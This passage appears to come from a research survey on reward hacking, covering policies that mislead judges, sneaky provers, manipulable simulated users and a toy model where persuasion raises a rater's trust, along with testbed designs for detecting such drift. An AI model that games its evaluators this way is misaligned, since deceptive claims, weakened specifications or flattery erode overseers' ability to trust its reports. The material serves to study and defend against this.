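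Judges from two other model families also accepted the policy's wrong answers more often after training. A Llama judge's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's rose from 76% to 92%. Neither judge was used in the original training, so the policy can't have succeeded merely by altering its judge. Requiring agreement among these two judges and one from the policy's own family still let through 55% of the wrong answers.

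Because the policy's accuracy was low, there were many wrong answers it could mislead its judge into accepting. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because only accepted wrong answers widen it. With 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 percentage points, and in this experiment it reached about 74. Zhou had kept accuracy low by asking for short answers without step-by-step reasoning. When the model could reason at length and reached an accuracy of about 84%, the gap was only 9 points.

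When the judge had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could still see the policy's answer. When it was only told to solve the problem itself, it accepted 72%. When the reward came from a version of the judge that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, that judge accepted no wrong answers in the audit, even after training.

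*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found this pattern with model judges. Policies earned high rewards from small judges, but their scores from a much larger judge eventually fell. Using small judges that reasoned before scoring delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The larger judge's scores served as the true reward, so that reward was only as reliable as the larger model.

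*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a reward that did change. Policies exploited a small judge by writing long replies and asking needless questions. The experimenters added filters and a reward based on length, and the policies found other exploits. The experimenters changed the reward in response to the policies, as happened in the training of Composer, but the policies gained nothing from causing the change.

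### Users with memory

A policy could change its rater more if the rater remembered earlier interactions. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) built a model that predicts a user's feedback on a recommended item from that user's recorded history. When the experimenters changed past five-star ratings to one star and kept the new item the same, the predicted interest dropped sharply. They also ran recommendation policies against the simulated user for ten turns and compared the total rewards.

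A rater of this kind can score the same item differently depending on its history. But in the first test the experimenters edited the history themselves, and the ten-turn loop tested whether the simulator might suit longer training. Neither test shows a policy learning to change the user to get a higher rating. The total reward in the loop also came from the simulator, with no independent measure of what was good for the user.

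*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) trained policies on simulated users with memory. Each simulated worker has levels of health and trust that change over time, and the policy learns which recommendations bring the most long-term reward. However, the reward is a fixed formula that balances health against productivity, not a rating from the worker, so the policy can change the worker without changing how a given result is scored.

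### Are simulated users realistic enough?

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their design are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that lead to higher ratings. A sceptic could say that they designed the simulated users to produce this result. They reply that their argument doesn't depend on most people rewarding harmful replies. Even if only a small minority would, a policy may learn to find and target that minority, as it did when 2% of users were gameable.

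That reply is convincing for therapy-talk, the environment where they tested it, but weaker for action-advice. Williams and colleagues suggest that a policy could learn which users are likely to enjoy a harmful action in the short term. The experiment with 2% gameable users showed that a policy can target people who already give exploitable feedback. But each conversation had only one reply, so the experiment didn't test whether a policy can find a small minority whose later ratings it could change.

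Two experiments with real people support the basic finding about gameable raters. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained. Williams and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate of what policies could do with users. A policy usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator judging its answer but may know a good deal about a user.

In the other study, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social-media users. A frozen model played 20 different characters, who each saw two messages and picked one. After training, the models won more of these contests, but in nine of ten comparisons they also wrote more harmful content. For example, the share of one model's social-media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. A language model judged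 whether the content was harmful, and human evaluators checked its accuracy.

For one of the sales models, El and Zou also asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% success rate with simulated customers, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. The test doesn't show that deception caused the gain, because the share of that model's descriptions containing a misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

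Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than a test with people. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained agents on learned simulations of users and evaluated the agents with a panel of nine simulated users, but hasn't tested them on people. It warns that simulators from different model families may share biases, and that its measures don't cover users' trust or long-term welfare.

Realism matters more for reward sources that respond to the policy than for gameable ones. To show that a rater is gameable, an experimenter only needs to find people who would approve a bad answer, as Wen and colleagues did. A claim about a responsive rater also depends on how a person's ratings change after the policy has influenced that person. In action-advice, the experimenters built in this change by giving users a good experience after the harmful action. Neither experiment with real people measured it.

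## How to build a testbed whose reward source adapts and whose truth can be checked

To study manipulation of a reward source, an experimenter needs a source that the policy can change, training that credits the policy for changing it, and a true reward that doesn't change with the source. In the action-advice simulation of Williams and colleagues, a policy could gain by putting a user in a more generous state, but the experimenters had no separate score for how well users fared. Two other lines of work have such a score. One retrains a verifier on problems with known answers, and the other shifts the labels of people who judge a task with a known reward.

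### Verifiers retrained against deceptive provers

In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions and another, usually weaker, model estimates whether they are correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used such a game to train models to write solutions that people can check easily. The problems were grade-school maths with known answers, so a program could check whether a solution was right.

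The prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. Training rewards the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. Each round starts by training the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains against it. A solution that scores no better than the average of its batch gets a reward of −1. If a solution scores above the average, its reward is the margin when its correctness matches the prover's role, and the negative of the margin otherwise.

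In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to reach that point. The two roles shared one network, which might have slowed the sneaky prover, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of the attackers found an exploit within 8,000 steps after the first round. Against a verifier with a thousandth of the compute, two of the three attacks kept working until the last of five rounds.

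The game worked less well at extreme verifier sizes. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause.

Seventy-five people also judged the helpful prover's solutions, with 45 seconds for each. They were more accurate on solutions from later rounds, so the benefit was not limited to the small verifier. Sneaky solutions from later rounds were harder for people to catch, but this result comes from a flawed pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month.

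The verifier in this game is policy-responsive because it learns from what earlier provers wrote. The sneaky prover's reward also gives it the separate goal that the Campbell's law model requires. But the verifier's response works against the provers, because each retraining teaches it to score their earlier tricks lower. Both models restart from the same initial weights each round, and only the mix of training examples carries over. No prover is rewarded for its effect on the next verifier.

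A variant of the game shows how provers can still undermine a verifier's training by accident. In it, a prover received a fixed penalty for any solution whose correctness didn't match its role, however convincing the solution was. The sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors. A very small classifier could indeed tell the roles apart throughout this variant. Under the main reward, it could tell them apart by the end of the first round, but in the last round it did hardly better than chance.

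Another variant removes the roles and rewards the prover only for the verifier's score, making it a form of iterated RLHF with true labels. Each round ran until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, and samples from the whole round were then added to the verifier's training data. Overoptimisation generally took longer to set in during later rounds, although one size of verifier lost some of this gain. In the pilot, people judged solutions from later rounds no more accurately than those from earlier rounds.

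The helpful prover, trained to write easily checked solutions, solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) closed most of that gap by training a solver for correctness, freezing it, and then training a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. A sneaky translator received the correct answer so that it could avoid it, and wrote convincing arguments for other answers.

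The solver and translators started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 1,024 test problems, the translated solutions were 56.9% correct, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a prover trained in roughly the older way. Kim and Lee report two rounds, and the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong arguments in the second. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They note that the older design may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

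Both games rely on known answers to correct the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues call these answers a prerequisite and leave training without them to later work. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that when evaluator and policy develop together, rewards generated entirely by the model itself often fail to produce a reliable evaluator, and training still needs preference data from people.

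### People whose labels move while the true reward stays put

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught human raters a delivery game on a grid, including how many points each object and type of terrain was worth, and then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. The points give every path a known true reward.

People can compare paths by partial return, which is the sum of the points collected along each path, or by regret, which is how far each path falls short of the best available moves. Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. A path that picks up coins while leading away from the goal can collect more points than a path that heads for the goal but stops short of it. People who compare partial return would then prefer the first path, while people who compare regret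 would prefer the second.

The experimenters tried to shift people towards one criterion or the other, and compared their labels with those of a control group:

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to use the criterion | 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
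| The same teaching, followed by labelling in a different game | 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Significant (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

Rewording could also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, one question was meant to favour a third criterion, based on how much a path changes the total points a player can expect. It shifted labels significantly towards regret, but not significantly towards that criterion.

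Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained reward functions on the labels and measured how well the resulting policies played under the true points. The shifted labels usually led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's labels did. But reward functions trained on labels from people who had learned to use partial return did comparatively poorly, even though those people followed it closely. A testbed therefore needs to measure the shift in labels separately from its effect on the true reward.

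These experiments show that people's labels can change even when they have just learned the true reward. However, the experimenters caused the change, not a policy, and they did so to get better training data. They also compared separate groups instead of following the same people over time. To turn the study into a testbed for manipulation, an experimenter could let the policy write a short comment on each path. If the wording of a question can change which criterion people use, the wording of a comment might too.

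### An illustration with a rater who learns to trust

A small invented example shows how the missing parts could fit together. Suppose a policy writes five answers in a row for the same rater. Each answer has a true quality V and a claimed quality C. In a coding task, V could be the share of hidden tests that a program passes, and C the share that the policy says it passes. The rater has a level of trust θ between 0 and 1 and gives each answer the score

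(1 − θ)V + θC.

The rater checks everything when θ = 0 and believes whatever the policy claims when θ = 1. Training maximises the total score over the five rounds, but the true reward is the total of V.

The policy can do honest work, with V = C = 0.6, which scores 0.6 at any level of trust and leaves trust unchanged. Or it can persuade, with V = 0.3 and C = 1, which scores 0.3 + 0.7θ. Each persuasive answer also raises θ by 0.25, up to the maximum of 1. If trust starts at 0, five persuasive answers score as follows:

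| Round | Trust when the rater scores the answer | Score for persuasion | Score for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 3.25 | 3.0 |

Persuasion scores higher than honest work, although its true reward is 1.5, against 3.0 for honest work. If the experimenter freezes trust at 0, persuasion scores 0.3 in every round and honest work always scores higher. So far, this matches the fixed-source view.

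If the experimenter freezes trust at 0.5, persuasion scores 0.65 in every round and again totals 3.25, even though the rater never changes. An experimenter who saw only the total score and the true reward could not tell this gullible but constant rater from one whose trust the policy had raised. Persuasion wins at any frozen trust above 3/7, or about 0.43.

A responsive rater doesn't guarantee that training will find the manipulation, either. With one persuasive answer and four honest ones, the total is 2.7. With two, three and four persuasive answers it is 2.575, 2.625 and 2.85. Only persuading in all five rounds beats honesty. If a policy persuades in each round with probability p, its average gain over complete honesty is

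1.75p² − 1.5p.

This falls until p reaches 3/7 and then rises. Training that improves the policy in small steps will therefore push a policy that persuades less often than that towards complete honesty, and one that persuades more often towards complete persuasion. A stronger policy that could work out the value of persuading five times in a row might reach complete persuasion even from an honest start. An experiment with a responsive rater might find no manipulation just because of how often the policy persuaded at the start, so the experimenter should vary that starting rate.

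The result also depends on how training assigns credit. If training rewarded each answer only for its own score, a persuasive first answer would earn 0.3 less than an honest one and get no credit for later rounds. But two persuasive answers written by chance would raise trust to 0.5, and from then on each persuasive answer would score higher than an honest one. The policy could then exploit a rise in trust that training never rewarded it for causing.

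The policy must also have no way to alter what V measures. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes how a policy can do this even when the checker is a proof system. If the policy can change its program's specification, it can weaken the specification until almost any program satisfies it, exclude difficult inputs, or insert an assumption that the checker accepts without proof. The paper's training method therefore includes a separate audit for such tricks, and the audit's verdict overrides the checker's. In the trust example, the experimenter should fix the hidden tests before training and run them where the policy cannot access them.

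### Separating better answers from a changed source

The trust example also suggests how to measure manipulation. When a policy's score rises, part of the gain may come from answers that the original source would also have scored more highly, and the rest from a change in the source. Let S₀ be the source before training and S₁ the source afterwards, and let a₀ and a₁ be the policy's old and new answers. Then

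S₁(a₁) − S₀(a₀) = [S₀(a₁) − S₀(a₀)] + [S₁(a₁) − S₀(a₁)].

The first bracket is the gain under the original source, and the second is the drift of the source. Zhou obtained the first kind of figure by showing new answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. In the trust example, trust differs from round to round, so the calculation uses the trust that each answer met. A switch from honest work to persuasion then gives:

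| Trust | Change in total score | Gain under the original source | Drift | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Frozen at 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Responsive, starting at 0 | +0.25 | −1.5 | +1.75 | −1.5 |

The gullible rater and the responsive rater, which looked the same before, now differ clearly. But an experimenter who measured drift by rescoring only the old, honest answers would find none, because those answers score 0.6 at every level of trust.

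A fixed probe set helps the experimenter see how the reward source changes during training. The experimenter chooses answers of known quality before training and scores them again at intervals with the current source. The set needs to include answers that claim to be better than they are, because only those expose a change in how much the source trusts an answer's claims. The experimenter should keep the probe answers out of the policy's training and report the results separately for each type of answer.

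*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) develops a similar method for companies that monitor their products with a language-model judge. When the average score falls, the product may have become worse, or the supplier may have changed the judge without notice. To tell which happened, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed "anchor set" of items with human labels. Changes to the product can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

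Li detects a change in the gap with a statistical test that works like a series of bets. The test starts with one unit of wealth, and each bet stakes part of it on the gap having moved from its original average. An alarm is raised when the wealth reaches 1/α. If the judge hasn't changed, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches this threshold is at most α. For R scoring criteria and two directions of change, the threshold rises to 2R/α. A company can check the result after every observation without adding false alarms. By contrast, a common test on a rolling window raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

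Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge. When the judge silently changed from one Gemini model to another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. A stricter prompt for the judge also distorted the measurement of the product, but the method still identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. With summaries instead of the original material, it did so in all 240 runs.

Averages can hide a change that affects only one kind of answer. When Li monitored the product itself, a mild decline confined to one topic never triggered an alarm in the pooled scores, but separate scores for each topic revealed it. The same problem could arise in *J-Zero* (2026), which trains a task-writer, a solver and a judge together. It tests the judge from every iteration on a fixed benchmark, where average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. That is good evidence against a general decline,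 but the judge could still have grown more lenient towards some habit of the solver that the benchmark barely covers.

If the rater is a program, the experimenter can score the probe set with a saved copy, so that the scoring doesn't change the rater's trust. People can't be copied and may remember answers they have seen, so it would be better to use separate groups of raters or new probe answers of matched quality. The quality recorded for each probe answer also has to be correct. When Hong and colleagues prepared the first training data for their reward model, they kept only solutions on which an answer-checking program and a language model agreed, which left 58,700 of about 65,000. The same rule would leave fewer mislabeled answers in the probe set, but it would also drop some of the borderline answers on which a rater might be easiest to sway.

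### Showing that the policy caused the change

A probe set can show that a source changed, but not why. Supplier updates, random variation and a policy's persuasion may each change the same probe scores. To find the cause, an experimenter has to vary the policy and the source independently.

The basic experiment crosses two strengths of policy with two kinds of source:

| | Frozen source | Responsive source |
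|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | The standard testbed, where ordinary overoptimisation is possible but drift is not | Shows whether a weak policy will change its source if it can and training rewards it |
| Strong policy | Shows whether ability leads to deliberate strategies against a source that can't change | Shows whether ability makes a policy more likely to change its source |

The frozen column should include more than one level of trust. If the only frozen rater had trust 0, persuasion would seem to happen only because the rater responds to the policy. A rater frozen at 0.5 shows how much persuasion gullibility alone can produce.

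*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that training against a learned verifier amounts to attacking it, so a sufficiently capable policy will eventually break a verifier that stays fixed. The survey calls this "Adversarial Goodharting", although the verifier never changes. In the crossed experiment, this would appear as a gain under the original source without any drift.

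The experimenter also needs to define a "strong" policy. One way would be to describe the rater's rule to each policy before training and ask for the highest-scoring plan. A policy that still can't find the persuasive plan is weak for this purpose. If a policy can find the plan when told the rule but doesn't learn it in training, the obstacle is more likely to be exploration or credit assignment than ability.

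Some recent work already varies the source in this way. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trained an evaluator on answers from either the original policy or the current one, and trained policies with either the earlier or the updated evaluator. Training the evaluator on the current policy's answers brought larger gains, while continuing to train it on the original policy's answers could make it worse. In *EvoLM* (2026), an evaluator that kept changing alongside the policy produced a better policy than one that stayed frozen during policy training. Both comparisons test whether updating the evaluator helps, which is what practitioners want to know. An experiment on manipulation would also need policies of different strengths and a measure of drift.

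The crossed experiment leaves one ambiguity. A policy trained with a responsive source may persuade because persuasion raises trust, or because trust is rising anyway and persuasion is rewarded once trust is high. A replay control can separate these explanations. The experimenter records how the source changed during one training run, then trains a new policy from the same starting point with a source that repeats those changes whatever the new policy does.

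In the trust example, suppose recorded trust rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. With the replayed source, the best plan is to work honestly in rounds 1 and 2 and persuade in rounds 3, 4 and 5. This scores 3.675, with a true reward of 2.1. Persuading in the first two rounds would lower the score by 0.425, because the replayed trust rises anyway. With the responsive source, a policy has to accept that loss to raise trust and score more in the later rounds. If a policy persuades early with the responsive source but not with the replayed one, that is evidence that training rewarded it for changing its rater.

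The comparison works only if both policies can tell which round they are in. The replay should also match the stage of training, because the original policy may have raised trust very little at first. Krueger and colleagues' context swapping uses a related idea, giving one learner the benefit of another's actions.

The experimenter could sharpen the test by adding an answer that is useless except for its effect on trust. Suppose a flattering answer has V = C = 0.1 and raises trust by 0.5. It scores 0.1 under every frozen rater, at any level of trust, so honest work always scores higher. With the responsive rater, the best plan is to flatter once and then persuade four times, which scores 3.575 with a true reward of 1.3. Choosing flattery would be the kind of sacrifice Armstrong and colleagues describe, one that raises the score only if it changes the reward source. A policy might still flatter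 from habit, but the replay control would reveal that, because flattery brings no benefit there.

### Objections to the design

This experiment can't show how quickly real people come to trust a chatbot, or whether they do at all, because its designer chose the rule that persuasion raises trust by 0.25. It can show whether training finds the higher-reward plan. The rule alone doesn't determine that, since the result also depended on how often the policy persuaded at the start. The experimenter can also vary the rule, for instance so that each exposed exaggeration lowers trust. A policy that persuaded just as much under that rule would not be responding to the reward for raising trust.

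With a learned source, the designer would not have to write down how the reward model reacts to the policy. In Cooper, the method of Hong and colleagues, a fixed program checks the labels behind every update to the reward model. An experimenter could replace a growing share of these labels with the policy's own claims about which responses are right, and still use the known answers to compute the true reward. The styles that misled Kirchner and colleagues' verifier suggest that learned sources can react in ways their designers did not plan. Such reactions are harder to interpret, so it would make sense to start with the written rule.

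Another objection is that a simulated rater is itself a frozen program, so the policy has merely found a sequence of five answers that a fixed function overrates. This is mathematically correct, but it would be equally true of a person whose reactions we could fully predict. It also leaves out whether replacing the rater would help, which matters in practice. With the responsive source, bringing in a new rater with trust 0 for every answer would reduce persuasion from 3.25 to 1.5. Replacement would achieve nothing if every new rater arrived with trust 0.5, and the remedy would then be raters who check more carefully.

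The hardest objection to answer is that influence may matter least on tasks with checkable answers. A rater can recheck a sum but has no answer key for what is fair or harmful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form preferences on the spot from cues in the context, and that this is common for value judgements like these. They found that annotators in two RLHF datasets were systematically inconsistent. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

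However, the rater may be unable to check an answer that the experimenter can check. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, working under time pressure, approved many programs that failed the experimenters' tests. Participants in the delivery game knew what every object was worth and still changed how they compared paths. A testbed can therefore use a task with a known answer and still let the policy influence the rating, by limiting the rater's time or information.

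That still doesn't cover judgements of value, where people may have no settled standard for a policy to change. An experimenter could ask raters the same value questions before and after they talk to a policy, and compare their answers with those of raters who talked to a different policy. This would measure how much each policy changed its raters' answers, but it would provide no true reward for judging whether the change was for the worse.
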